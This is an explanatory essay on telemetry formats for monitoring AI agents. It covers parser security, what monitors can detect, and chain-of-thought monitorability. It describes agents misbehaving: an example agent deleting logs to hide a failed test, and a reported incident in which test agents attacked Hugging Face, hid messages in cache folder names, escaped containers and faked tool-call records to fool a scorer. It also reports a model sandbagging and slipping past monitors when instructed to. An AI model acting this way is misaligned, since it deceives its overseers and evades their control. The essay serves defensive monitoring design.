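# Telemetry formats for AI oversight between numeric records and free prose

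## Formats between numbers and prose, and what reads them

Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system emits about its own activity. Engineers collect it from servers, aircraft and now AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call outside programs (tools) and decide for themselves what to do next. A monitor, which may be software, another language model or a person, examines the telemetry for misbehaviour. The format of the records determines how much of the agent's activity the monitor can examine and how much the agent's words can affect the monitor's own code and judgement. Purely numeric records give the agent almost no way to influence the monitor through words but provide little evidence, while a full transcript shows the monitor nearly everything and leaves it far more open to that influence.

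Every format has to represent a session like this short one in some way. A user writes, "Clean up the old build files." (29 bytes). The agent reasons, "The build folder is large. I will also delete the logs so the failed test is not seen." (86 bytes). It then calls the shell tool, which runs operating-system commands, with the argument "rm -rf build/ logs/" (19 bytes). This command deletes both folders without asking for confirmation. The shell returns exit code 0, which conventionally means success. The user asked only for the build files to be deleted, but the agent also deleted the logs to hide the failed test.

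Monitors today usually get such a session in full. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list what agent logs can hold: prompts and instructions, the model's replies, its chain-of-thought reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which specifies a log for agent sessions, a modern harness (the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls) already records all of this in full. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software telemetry, also has conventions for naming model calls, tool executions and agent invocations. The main open choice is therefore which of these things to send and how to encode them as bytes.

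The most numeric format records each event as four 4-byte numbers: a sequence number, the milliseconds since the session began, a code for the kind of event, and a value. The value is the length of the text for a message, a piece of reasoning or a tool call, and the exit code for a result. The example session takes four records, or 64 bytes, with the values 29, 86, 19 and 0. A session in which the agent deleted only the build folder would produce the same records except for slightly different text lengths.

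The other extreme is prose, or prose inside JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields in nested braces. The tool call might be written as `{"tool":"shell","arguments":{"command":"rm -rf build/ logs/"}}`. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a fuller example, an audit entry for reading one file. The entry has separate nested objects for the session and the plan, half a dozen identifiers, a hash of the user's intent, and an English sentence on the purpose of the step.

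Four formats lie between these extremes:

- Length-prefixed records keep the text, but put before each field a number that gives its size in bytes, so that the receiver can copy the field without searching it for quotation marks or braces.
- A restricted character alphabet also keeps text, but admits only a short list of characters and leaves out those that later programs treat as commands or markup.
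- Numbered tools with unread arguments replace the tool's name with a number from a fixed list and carry the arguments as an opaque blob, a run of bytes that the receiver stores without interpreting it.
- Escrow by hash sends a digest (the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function) and keeps the raw text in separate storage, which opens only under set conditions.

Designers are already combining these ideas. For example, the protocol in *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) sends canonical records of state changes and observations, along with references to opaque evidence.

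### What a one-way link stops

A one-way link carries data from the watched system to the monitor and nothing in return. The hardware that enforces this, called a data diode, can be simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70 from two fibre-optic media converters and a splitter, with electrical tape over the receiver's transmitting port. An attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall can rewrite its rules, but can't use a software flaw to remove the tape.

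When an agent is at the sending end, this arrangement prevents the monitor, or anyone who takes it over, from sending commands to the watched system. The agent gets no reply over the link that it could use to work out what the monitor noticed, and data that has reached the monitor cannot leak back over the link.

A diode protects the monitor less than the system it watches. Story and den Besten draw on two classical security models that explain why. The Bell-LaPadula model implies that a system from which nothing can leave will keep its secrets even after an attacker compromises it. The monitor has that guarantee, as far as the link is concerned. The Biba model implies that a trusted system is safe from less trusted ones if it cannot receive anything from them. That guarantee covers the watched system but not the monitor, which must receive data to do its job.

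Government guidance on such links draws the same conclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists central audit and monitoring among the common uses, and treats malicious content moving from the less trusted side to the more trusted side as a first-order threat. It warns that a diode with no further enforcement is not enough. The usual remedy is to add a separate content inspector. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* describes the inspector as examining the data under approved policies while the diode enforces the direction of flow. The inspector is another program that reads what the agent wrote. An attack on any of these readers could do damage without a return path, because code running on the monitor could silence an alarm or alter the stored record.

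Without a return path, the receiver cannot ask for a lost packet again. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99% of packet loss came from a receiving program that processed packets too slowly, and a common transfer tool, netcat, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. A format that is slow to parse may therefore cause records to be lost, unless the monitor stores the bytes before parsing them. According to *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a missing entry in ordinary telemetry may mean that nothing happened, that sampling dropped it, or that the agent has died. Sequence numbers at least let the monitor detect that records are missing.

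### Who writes the records, and who chooses the words

All of these formats depend on the assumption that a recorder outside the agent's reach writes the records. The recorder numbers the events, timestamps them, counts the bytes and sends the records over the link. The agent cannot skip or edit records, or send bytes of its own. If it could, even the 64 bytes of numbers would be useless, because the agent could write whatever numbers it liked.

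The assumption does not cover content. Of the 134 bytes of text in the example session, the agent wrote 105 and the user wrote 29. The agent also picked the tool, though from a list that someone else drew up. It can influence the numbers too, but more weakly. It decides how long its messages are, and by adding "; true" to the end of its command, it could have made the shell report success whether or not the deletion worked. In longer sessions, tool results also bring in third-party text, such as web pages and files. Having the recorder sign each record would not change this, because an honest recorder signs the agent's words along with its own numbers.

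The recorder must also write its output correctly. Many programs build structured text by joining fixed strings to their input, and Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, identify this as the root of injection attacks on databases and web pages. If a recorder built JSON this way, the agent could put a quotation mark in a command to close the field early, then add a false field after it. To prevent such attacks, Bratus and colleagues propose an "unparser", the only component allowed to write output, which encodes every special character according to the output's grammar.

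### Grammars, parsers and recognisers

A grammar is the set of rules that says which byte sequences are valid messages. For the numeric record, the whole grammar is that a message has sixteen bytes and that bytes nine to twelve hold a number from 1 to 4. A parser is the code that turns incoming bytes into data structures that the rest of a program can use. A recogniser only checks a whole message against the grammar and accepts or rejects it before any other code uses the contents. Length-prefixed records make this order fairly easy to follow, and some projects back it with machine-checked proofs. The opposite is what Bratus and colleagues call a shotgun parser, in which the checks are scattered through the program and other code reads fields before the program has established that the whole message is valid.

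In *Parsers*, a keynote to the Workshop on Language-Theoretic Security (LangSec), Wallach (2025) describes parsers as the outer edge of every program's attack surface, since they turn bytes that may come from an attacker into structures that the program trusts. In his slides, he attributes 80% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ to hand-written parsers, but he marks the figure "(allegedly)", so it should be treated as unconfirmed.

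His worked cases are better evidence. One research team used a language model and program analysis to test Open5GS, open-source software for the core of a 5G telephone network. The team found 42 bugs across four protocols, 41 of which were confirmed. In two of the protocols, 37 bugs let an attacker crash the server or run code on it because the program copied a field from a message without first checking its length. These protocols use binary formats that include lengths, so a compact encoding does not provide protection by itself.

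Text formats have also caused problems. Wallach had university students write a JSON parser over two weeks. During the project, a well-known Java string library failed a simple test with random input, and Java's regular-expression engine ran out of memory on single strings longer than 10 kilobytes, a length an agent's reasoning can easily exceed.

Memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing beyond the end of a buffer, prevent the worst of these outcomes. The parser's output can still be wrong, however, and Wallach points out that programs base security decisions on it. A monitor uses it to decide whether to raise an alarm. JSON does not define what should happen when the same key appears twice in an object, so a filter may keep the first "command" value while the analyst's screen shows the last.

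### Counting the parse surface

The parse surface is everything on the monitor's side whose behaviour depends on the structure or content of incoming data. We can compare it across formats by counting five things, here for the numeric record and a JSON transcript of the same session.

| What to count | Numeric record | JSON transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Branches that depend on the data | Two: is the event code valid, and is the sequence number the next one | Seven kinds of value at each position, and nine kinds of escape inside each string |
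| Length arithmetic | None; every record has 16 bytes | None in the format; the parser scans for the end of each string |
| Nesting | None | Unlimited |
| Valid encodings of the 19-byte command | The record omits the command | At least 524,288 |
| Later decoding stages | Display of numbers | Character decoding, escapes, then a database, a web page, a shell-syntax checker or a model |

Branches matter because at each one the sender's data determines the parser's next step. Bratus, Patterson and Shubina (2015), in *The Bugs We Have to Kill*, argue that the more context a parser has to keep to read the next element, the more likely it is to go wrong. They call a sufficiently complex input format "indistinguishable from bytecode", meaning that the message becomes a program and the parser the machine that runs it. The numeric reader only has to remember the last sequence number between records.

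JSON has an advantage over many binary formats, in which nested objects each declare a length that must agree with the others and with the length of the whole message. The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of lengths, from three pairs for three lengths to 45 for ten. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, came from one missing comparison. The attacker sent a four-byte message with an inner length of 65,535, and the server copied that many bytes of its own memory into the reply. A one-way link would have blocked this attack by preventing the reply, but it would not protect against related flaws in which a false length makes the receiver write past the end of a buffer.

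A finite-state machine can read a flat record, but a format that allows nesting to any depth needs a parser with a stack to track which objects are still open. A checker written for a fixed depth fails on a message nested one level deeper, and an attacker can supply such a message. The trust assumption only partly protects against this, because the recorder controls only how the outer record nests. Agents commonly write tool arguments as JSON objects and can nest them as deeply as they choose.

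JSON allows any character to be written either as itself or as a numeric escape, so the 19-character command has at least 2 to the power 19 spellings, which is the table's figure of 524,288. A filter that searches the raw bytes for "rm -rf" will find the plain spelling but miss nearly all the others. Under the trust assumption, the recorder picks the spelling, so the agent cannot exploit this directly. The number of spellings still matters wherever two programs on the monitor's side may read the same bytes differently. The standard example is certificates for secure websites, whose encoding rules allow so much variety that researchers found over 20 ways in which different programs could interpret the same data, including the name of the site. A canonical encoding allows exactly one valid byte sequence for each meaning.

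A count of decoding stages has to include every program up to the last one that looks inside the text. The later stages are the easiest to leave out, because they often belong to someone else's software. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* warns that some code will eventually act on data that everyone took to be passive, if only to display it. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that looked up and ran code named in the strings it was given to log. A monitor's job is uncomfortably close to that library's. A recogniser that checks incoming messages cannot catch such an attack, because it checks the grammar of the message and not that of the database query or web page that another program will build from it.

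These counts rank formats but do not give the probability that an attack succeeds, and a short parser can still contain a fatal mistake. Public vulnerability lists offer some rough support for the ranking. In 2017 Bratus and colleagues counted 850 entries related to XML, an older text format, and 96 related to JSON. Of the XML entries, 216 involved external entities, a feature that makes the parser fetch other documents before it has finished checking the current one. JSON has no such feature. But the two formats also differ in age and in the kinds of software that use them, so the ninefold gap cannot be attributed entirely to syntax.

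### Text that a model or a person reads

The interpretive surface is the part of the parse surface that arises because a language model or a person reads the meaning of the text. The five counts do not measure it. Wallach quotes Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that grammatical text can be nonsense, and it can also be dangerous. A recogniser that admits English will accept the agent's 86 bytes about hiding the failed test, and it would also accept 86 bytes of reassuring lies or 86 bytes addressed to the monitor.

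Dubois and colleagues divide automated log scanners along this line. Programmatic scanners match strings and patterns, so they work only on the countable part of the surface. Scanners built on a language model add the interpretive part, which is useful because patterns miss a great deal. When Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals with the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few cases and missed others, since the models phrased their refusals in many ways. In the example session, a pattern can find "rm -rf", but connecting "so the failed test is not seen" with concealment requires a reader that can interpret the text.

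A language model or a person reading telemetry has no grammar that specifies in advance which inputs they will handle safely. A language model may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to examine (prompt injection). A person will not execute the text but may believe what it says.

One crude way to compare formats is to count the bytes of agent-chosen text that reach a reader who interprets them. For the example session, the count is 0 with the numeric records and 105 with the JSON transcript. This measure treats all bytes alike, although one well-placed sentence can mislead more than a page of build output. It is still useful for distinguishing formats that otherwise look similar. Length prefixes can make the parser much simpler, but the reader still receives all 105 bytes, while a digest withholds them until someone opens the escrow.

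## What a monitor can detect with and without the text

The number of agent-written bytes that reach a reader measures how exposed a monitor is. Comparing formats also requires a measure of what the monitor can learn from the records. The set of questions about a session that it can still answer is a more useful measure than record size, because 500 bytes of timestamps may not show what an agent deleted, while a 19-byte command would.

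### Content as answerable questions

A format is a function R that turns each possible session into a record. The monitor can answer a yes-or-no question about a session if and only if all sessions with the same record have the same answer. If two sessions share a record but have different answers, more careful analysis cannot help, because the monitor receives identical bytes for both.

He and Yu prove in *Agent-Native Telemetry* (Proposition 4.1) that a monitor can answer every yes-or-no question about sessions exactly from the records only if R is injective, meaning that it never maps two different sessions to the same record. Suppose that sessions A and B differ but produce the same record. A procedure that sees only the record must give both sessions the same answer to the question "Is this session A?", and that answer is wrong for one of them. He and Yu state the result for telemetry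 from servers and other infrastructure, but the proof does not depend on what the records describe, so the result also holds for agent sessions.

Many different commands could have produced the numeric record of the example session. The command "cp -r build/ backup" copies the build folder and deletes nothing, but it is 19 bytes long, like the command the agent actually ran. If the agent had run it instead, with the same timing and success status, the monitor would have received the same 64 bytes. About 4 × 10³⁷ strings of printable characters are 19 bytes long, although very few of them are working commands.

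Keeping every question also limits how small the records can be. He and Yu show that if the records satisfy the proposition and use a lossless code, their average length in bits is at least the Shannon entropy of the sessions, a measure of how unpredictable the sessions are. An agent's free text is much less predictable than a short list of event codes, so a format that keeps every question cannot be much smaller than a well-compressed transcript.

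An overseer needs far less than the full text, since details such as punctuation don't matter for detecting sabotage. The answer to a yes-or-no question fits in one bit, so two bytes can hold the answers to sixteen questions such as "Did the agent delete a file?" or "Did it contact an outside address?"

Sending answers instead of text saves the monitor work, but the recorder then has to determine those answers. It can easily report which tool ran. To report whether the agent was hiding something, it would have to interpret the agent's text, which could then mislead the recorder instead of the monitor.

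The list also has to be written before the session starts. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to start from a broad question and narrow it to a signal that a scanner can look for. "Why did the agent fail?" may become "Was a tool missing?", with the error message "command not found" as the signal. But they also mention a problem that researchers discovered only afterwards. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed file paths containing "/benchmark/", which revealed to the models that they were in a test. Someone writing the list in advance would probably not have thought to ask about file paths in error messages.

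A record is not useful merely because different sessions produce different records. For practical purposes, two different sessions never have the same digest, but a monitor cannot tell from the digest whether the agent deleted the logs unless someone supplies the text.

Because records can go missing, He and Yu accept an empty search result as proof that an event did not happen only if the sequence of records is complete and authentic. Even then, the proof covers only what the recorder can observe. If an agent starts a script that keeps running in the background, a complete log of tool calls shows that the script started but may not show anything it does later.

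Most questions about misbehaviour have no exact answer in any format, since even a reader of the full transcript can misjudge an agent. Experiments therefore report a monitor's recall, which is the share of bad sessions it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of good sessions it flags.

### What each part of the example session reveals

Each row of this table adds one kind of data to the rows above it.

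| What the monitor receives | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The four numeric records | The order and timing of the events; that one was a tool call and the tool reported success | Which tool the agent used, and for what |
| The tool's name, "shell" | The agent ran an operating-system command, which could have changed files | Whether it changed any |
| The arguments, "rm -rf build/ logs/" | The agent ordered the deletion of two folders | Whether the user wanted both gone |
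| The user's message | The request covered only the build files | Whether the agent misunderstood or had another aim |
| The agent's reasoning | The agent wrote that it would delete the logs to hide the failed test | Whether an agent that expected a reader would have written this |

The user's 29 bytes of text are worth recording because they take up little space, the agent had no part in writing them, and the deletion looks like routine cleaning without them. A format designed only around the agent's tool calls would leave them out.

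The arguments show what the agent ordered, whatever it wrote about its motives. If it had written "Both folders are out of date" instead, the monitor could still have seen that it deleted the logs against the request, but would probably have thought this was a mistake. With only the reasoning, the monitor would read of a plan to delete the logs but could not confirm that the agent carried it out.

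Numbers become more useful when a monitor can compare many sessions. Dubois and colleagues recommend counting messages and tokens (the word fragments that models process) to find unusual transcripts. For example, a successful run with suspiciously few steps may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. Analysts can use the counts to choose which sessions to read, but this helps only if someone has kept the text.

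### Structured records tested on injected faults

Even ordinary transcripts lack some useful fields. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that many failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another. One such transfer is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. They cite a test in which compaction programs kept, on average, only 17% of the users' constraints. Suppose a user wrote "keep the logs" early in a long session, the summary dropped it, and the agent later deleted the logs. A record of tool calls would show the deletion, but not that the agent had lost the instruction.

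In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes a structured record at each of eight kinds of transfer, while most of the full text stays in a separate store. The fields include identifiers and hashes of the input and output text, labels for how trustworthy its source is, and the approval behind each action. Deterministic checks compare these fields using fixed rules, while model checks use a language model to assess whether the transfer preserved the text's meaning.

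Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, although they included events that a careless monitor might flag, such as privileged actions with proper approval. The other 120 contained injected faults, twenty from each of six families:

- malicious instructions in a tool's output, with forged information about their source
- user constraints that disappeared during compaction
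- stored memories that lost the limits on how far the agent should rely on them
- old approvals that the agent reused after a rollback to an earlier state
- rollbacks that left discarded material in the model server's cache
- sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or passed on untrusted data.

The table compares four sets of records and checks. Its last column gives the share of faulty runs in which the monitor also found the exact step where the fault began.

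| Records and checks | Recall | False positive rate | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans, which are timed records of each stage of the agent's work, did not keep a lasting record of approvals, so the monitor flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. It also missed forged sources and changes inside the harness. With the tool-call log, the monitor raised no false alarms but missed contaminated memories, reused approvals and leftover cache contents.

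Deterministic checks on the transfer records caught 110 of the 120 faulty runs. They missed only runs in which compaction lost a constraint by paraphrasing it but kept every identifier. For example, a summary might turn "clean build/ but never touch logs/" into "clean build/ and logs/ carefully". Both folder names survive, so a string comparison finds no error, even though the agent now has permission to do what the user prohibited. Adding model checks raised the total to 118, but these checks require a language model to interpret text that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker could use that text to manipulate the check.

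Removing the identifiers that link each piece of text to its origin reduced the monitor's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Accuracy was 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

These results are weak evidence of how often such records would catch real misbehaviour, because Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the fields that catch them. An agent can misbehave without any of the six faults. In the example session, the agent may well have had permission to run "rm" in that folder, and no summary left anything out, so every transfer could pass its check while the agent destroyed the evidence of a failed test. The comparison also had no monitor that read the full transcript, so it is unclear how much of the gain a good reader could have achieved from ordinary text. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge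 that nobody has measured what fraction of lost constraints the model check catches in real failures.

Other work they cite independently supports at least the approval field. Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent sessions through a monitor with formal rules about the order of events. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. Reading the text doesn't guarantee detection either. Feng and colleagues tested whether ready-made models could detect when agents had failed to do something required of them, and the models found at most 49% of these failures in coding and terminal sessions. For narrow questions, structured records can work better than text. In He and Yu's own tests, a Claude model diagnosing the causes of server software faults scored 0.953 with their structured records and 0.867 with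 verbose JSON, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

### How much the reasoning adds

Fixed fields don't record the agent's motive, and most of the text that could reveal it is the agent's reasoning. In the example session, the reasoning makes up 86 of the 105 bytes the agent wrote, or about four fifths of the monitor's exposure to the agent's words. Whether sending it is worthwhile depends on how many more bad sessions a monitor catches with the reasoning than with actions alone. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses the same test to decide whether developers should work to keep reasoning readable. If that difference disappears, either because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitors have become better at judging actions, the paper recommends reconsidering how much priority to give readability.

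OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally made the models easier to monitor. The summary comes from a marketing blog and doesn't give the size of the difference, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

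*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors with and without the agent's reasoning on sessions in which the agent had a secret side task. The reasoning helped when the agent wrote openly about the side task and its tool calls contained no evidence of it. The paper still used actions alone as its main setting, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what really drives the agent. This is an argument for designing a telemetry format with action records good enough to monitor the agent without its reasoning, and treating the reasoning as an addition.

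That advice looks sounder after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses monitorability to mean the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" and significantly lower "full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. If full-context monitors saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning, the actions did not make up for the information lost from the reasoning.

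Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. The trade outlet Forkast reports system card scores for this control of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

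Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. It also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because either better behaviour or less revealing reasoning could lower it. OpenAI continues to monitor full sessions, including the reasoning, but says that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

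A model's reasoning can remain useful to a monitor even as its final answer becomes less so. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass data through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the reasoning or all messages, and on some tasks the gap widened as the number of loops rose. In several examples where the prompt contained a cue that could sway the model's answer, the answer became shorter with more loops and no longer mentioned the cue, while the reasoning still explicitly connected the cue to the answer. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

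### Findings from the Hugging Face transcripts

An incident in July 2026 shows which conclusions depend on which parts of the text. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

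The first warning came from numbers alone. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in Artifactory, the internal server from which they downloaded software packages, and a security investigation began the next day. But a count of requests could not have shown what the agents later did there. They discovered that they could create folders in the server's cache whose names other agents could read, and they used the names as messages. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A monitor that received only tool names would have recorded only that agents were running commands, as they were supposed to, because the messages were in the commands' arguments. OpenAI later found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the cache's path followed by "zz".

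Explaining the attack also required the agents' reasoning. METR used a language model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the program that would score their work. This was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to learn how to deceive the scorer. A defender who had seen only the break-in might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers, and protected those but not the scorer.

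The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were going beyond their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If an agent had run the same commands believing it had permission, the action log would have been identical, but that would suggest a different problem and remedy.

METR also asked whether any agent had considered alerting a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real instances, and none of those agents did it. An idea that an agent considers and drops does not appear in its tool calls, so without the reasoning METR could have established only that no agent alerted a human.

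In some sessions, the action records themselves were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they found ways to fake tool calls. They broke out of their containers (their isolated work environments) and replaced part of the system that executed the calls, so that a transcript could show one command while another ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run "echo REAL; sleep", which should print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The agent's reasoning confirmed that the trick had worked. Agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. An agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might be more careful.

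This breaks part of the assumption about a trustworthy recorder, because a recorder outside the container can correctly report which command the agent requested and still be wrong about what ran. Timestamps could have helped here, since the faked command returned immediately even though it contained an instruction to wait. Every 16-byte numeric record includes a timestamp, but METR's full-text transcripts had none for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct approximate times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

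Reading text on this scale is also expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and spent an estimated $400,000 in computing credits over six days. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. One did not make clear that an attacker's harmless-sounding description of a malicious code change was deceptive. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, so the figure of 97 out of 100 is less certain than it looks. The quotations and faked outputs are stronger evidence because people can read them directly.

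METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions for the investigation on July 29, sixteen days after the period under review ended. The questions covered the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and their efforts to conceal what they did. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board, and METR expanded and revised its findings substantially. If the telemetry format had sent only the answers to questions fixed in early July, the investigators would have had no transcripts to examine.

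## Length-prefixed records and the program that checks them

Length-prefixed records contain the whole text, so investigators can later ask questions that nobody had thought of when the session ran. Unlike JSON or line-based logs, these records don't require the receiver to search agent-written text to find where it ends.

### Delimiters and lengths

A delimited format marks the end of each field with a special character, called a delimiter. Many logs end an entry with a newline, and JSON ends a string with a quotation mark. The receiver examines every byte until it finds the delimiter, and the sender has to escape any delimiter that appears in the text. If the sender fails to escape a newline in a log or a quotation mark in JSON, an agent could add a false entry.

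Bernstein (1997), in *Netstrings*, defined a simple alternative that states the length first. A netstring consists of the length of the text in decimal digits, a colon, the text, and a comma. The length may not begin with extra zeros. The command from the example session becomes `19:rm -rf build/ logs/,`, which takes 23 bytes. A strict program reads it in five steps:

1. It reads "1". This is a digit other than zero, so the length so far is 1.
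2. It reads "9" and computes 1 × 10 + 9 = 19.
3. It reads the colon, which ends the number, and checks that 19 is within the largest length it accepts.
4. It copies the next 19 bytes without examining them.
5. It reads one more byte and rejects the netstring unless that byte is a comma.

The text needs no escaping because the program never looks for a delimiter inside it. Suppose the agent runs `echo ",4:safe,"`, a command that contains a complete netstring. The recorder counts 15 bytes and sends `15:echo ",4:safe,",`. The receiver copies all 15 bytes, including the false field, as plain content. Quotation marks, newlines and bytes that are not valid text also arrive unchanged. Framing the session's three texts this way adds 12 bytes to their 134.

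Bernstein's main security argument is that a delimited format doesn't give a string's length in advance, so the receiver must be prepared to allocate more memory as it reads. He blames a famous security hole in Finger, an early program for looking up users on other computers, on a programmer who avoided this trouble by using a fixed-size buffer and a function that didn't check whether the input fit. A length prefix lets the receiver reject an overlong string before storing any of it.

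The numeric records could carry text in much the same way, since each one already contains the length of its text. Appending the text to each 16-byte record gives 198 bytes for the whole session. However, the same four bytes hold a length for a message or tool call but an exit code for a result, so a receiver must check the event code before using them as a length. Otherwise it would read an exit code of 1 as one byte of text and start the next record a byte late. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a catalogue of design mistakes in input handling, Momot, Bratus and colleagues warn against giving a field special values that change its meaning. They accept two kinds of message sharing the same space if an earlier code identifies the kind, as the event code does here.

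### How length handling goes wrong

The receiver shouldn't assume that a record's length is correct. Bytes can change in transit, the recorder may have a bug, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with part of the system that ran their tool calls. A four-byte length can specify up to 4,294,967,295 bytes. A receiver that reserves that much memory as soon as it reads the length may crash, while one that waits for that much text will read the records that follow as part of it.

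Bernstein's sample code, which he offers as proof that netstrings are easy to read safely, accepts lengths that his grammar forbids. It reads the length with a standard C function that skips leading spaces and accepts extra zeros, so `019:` passes. The function also accepts `-1`, which the code's nine-character limit on the length does not block. On a typical 64-bit Linux machine, it converts −1 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible unsigned 64-bit number. The code then requests a buffer one byte larger than the length. That sum wraps round to zero (an integer overflow), so the program can copy the bytes that follow into a buffer with almost no room.

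Gerhards (2022), in *CVE-2022-24903*, describes a different fault at the same step in rsyslog, a widely used program that collects logs from other machines. Its "octet-counted framing" puts the message's length in digits before the message. The program compared the length with a maximum but kept writing digits into a buffer after the number had exceeded that maximum, so a sender could overrun the buffer by sending a very long number. The faulty modules received logs over TCP, which needs replies from the receiver to open a connection, so a one-way link would have blocked a direct attack. A relay on the monitor's side that passed the bytes on over TCP could still have delivered the attack.

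OSV's *CVE-2022-24903* (2022) rates the flaw 8.1 (high severity). Gerhards calls the rating a worst case, because operators should not expose log receivers to the internet and because the attacker can write only digits past the end of the buffer. He considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that an attacker could run code this way. Few senders used this kind of framing, but receivers detected and accepted it by default, so operators who had never chosen it were still running the faulty code. A monitor on a one-way link doesn't need to support two kinds of framing, since the same team can normally configure both ends.

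Finding a bug in one program doesn't reliably prevent similar bugs in others. Momot and colleagues report that the web server Nginx had an integer overflow in its handling of the lengths that precede chunks of web data. The bug went unnoticed for over ten years, although a very similar one in the Apache server was well understood in 2002. The Nginx parser was an explicit state machine, which should have made it easy to check, but its programmers wrote it by hand with 57 branching statements and 272 single-character cases, so auditors could not see the grammar in the code.

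Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that leaked server memory, came from a mismatch between two lengths. A heartbeat message contains a one-byte type, a two-byte payload length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of padding, and it travels inside an outer record with its own length. Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *EverParse* that the padding has no length field, so the receiver has to calculate its length by subtracting the payload length and the three bytes of type and length fields from the outer length. For an outer length of 4 and a claimed payload of 65,535, the padding would be −65,534 bytes long, so the message could not be valid. According to Farrow (2020), in *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, the software checked one length but used the other. Ramananandro and colleagues think that an explicit length before each of the two variable-length fields would likely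 have prevented Heartbleed.

A maximum length would have reduced the damage but not fixed the flaw. The standard limits a heartbeat message to 16,384 bytes, so enforcing that limit on the payload length would have blocked a claimed length of 65,535 bytes. A claimed length of 16,000 would still have leaked almost that many bytes.

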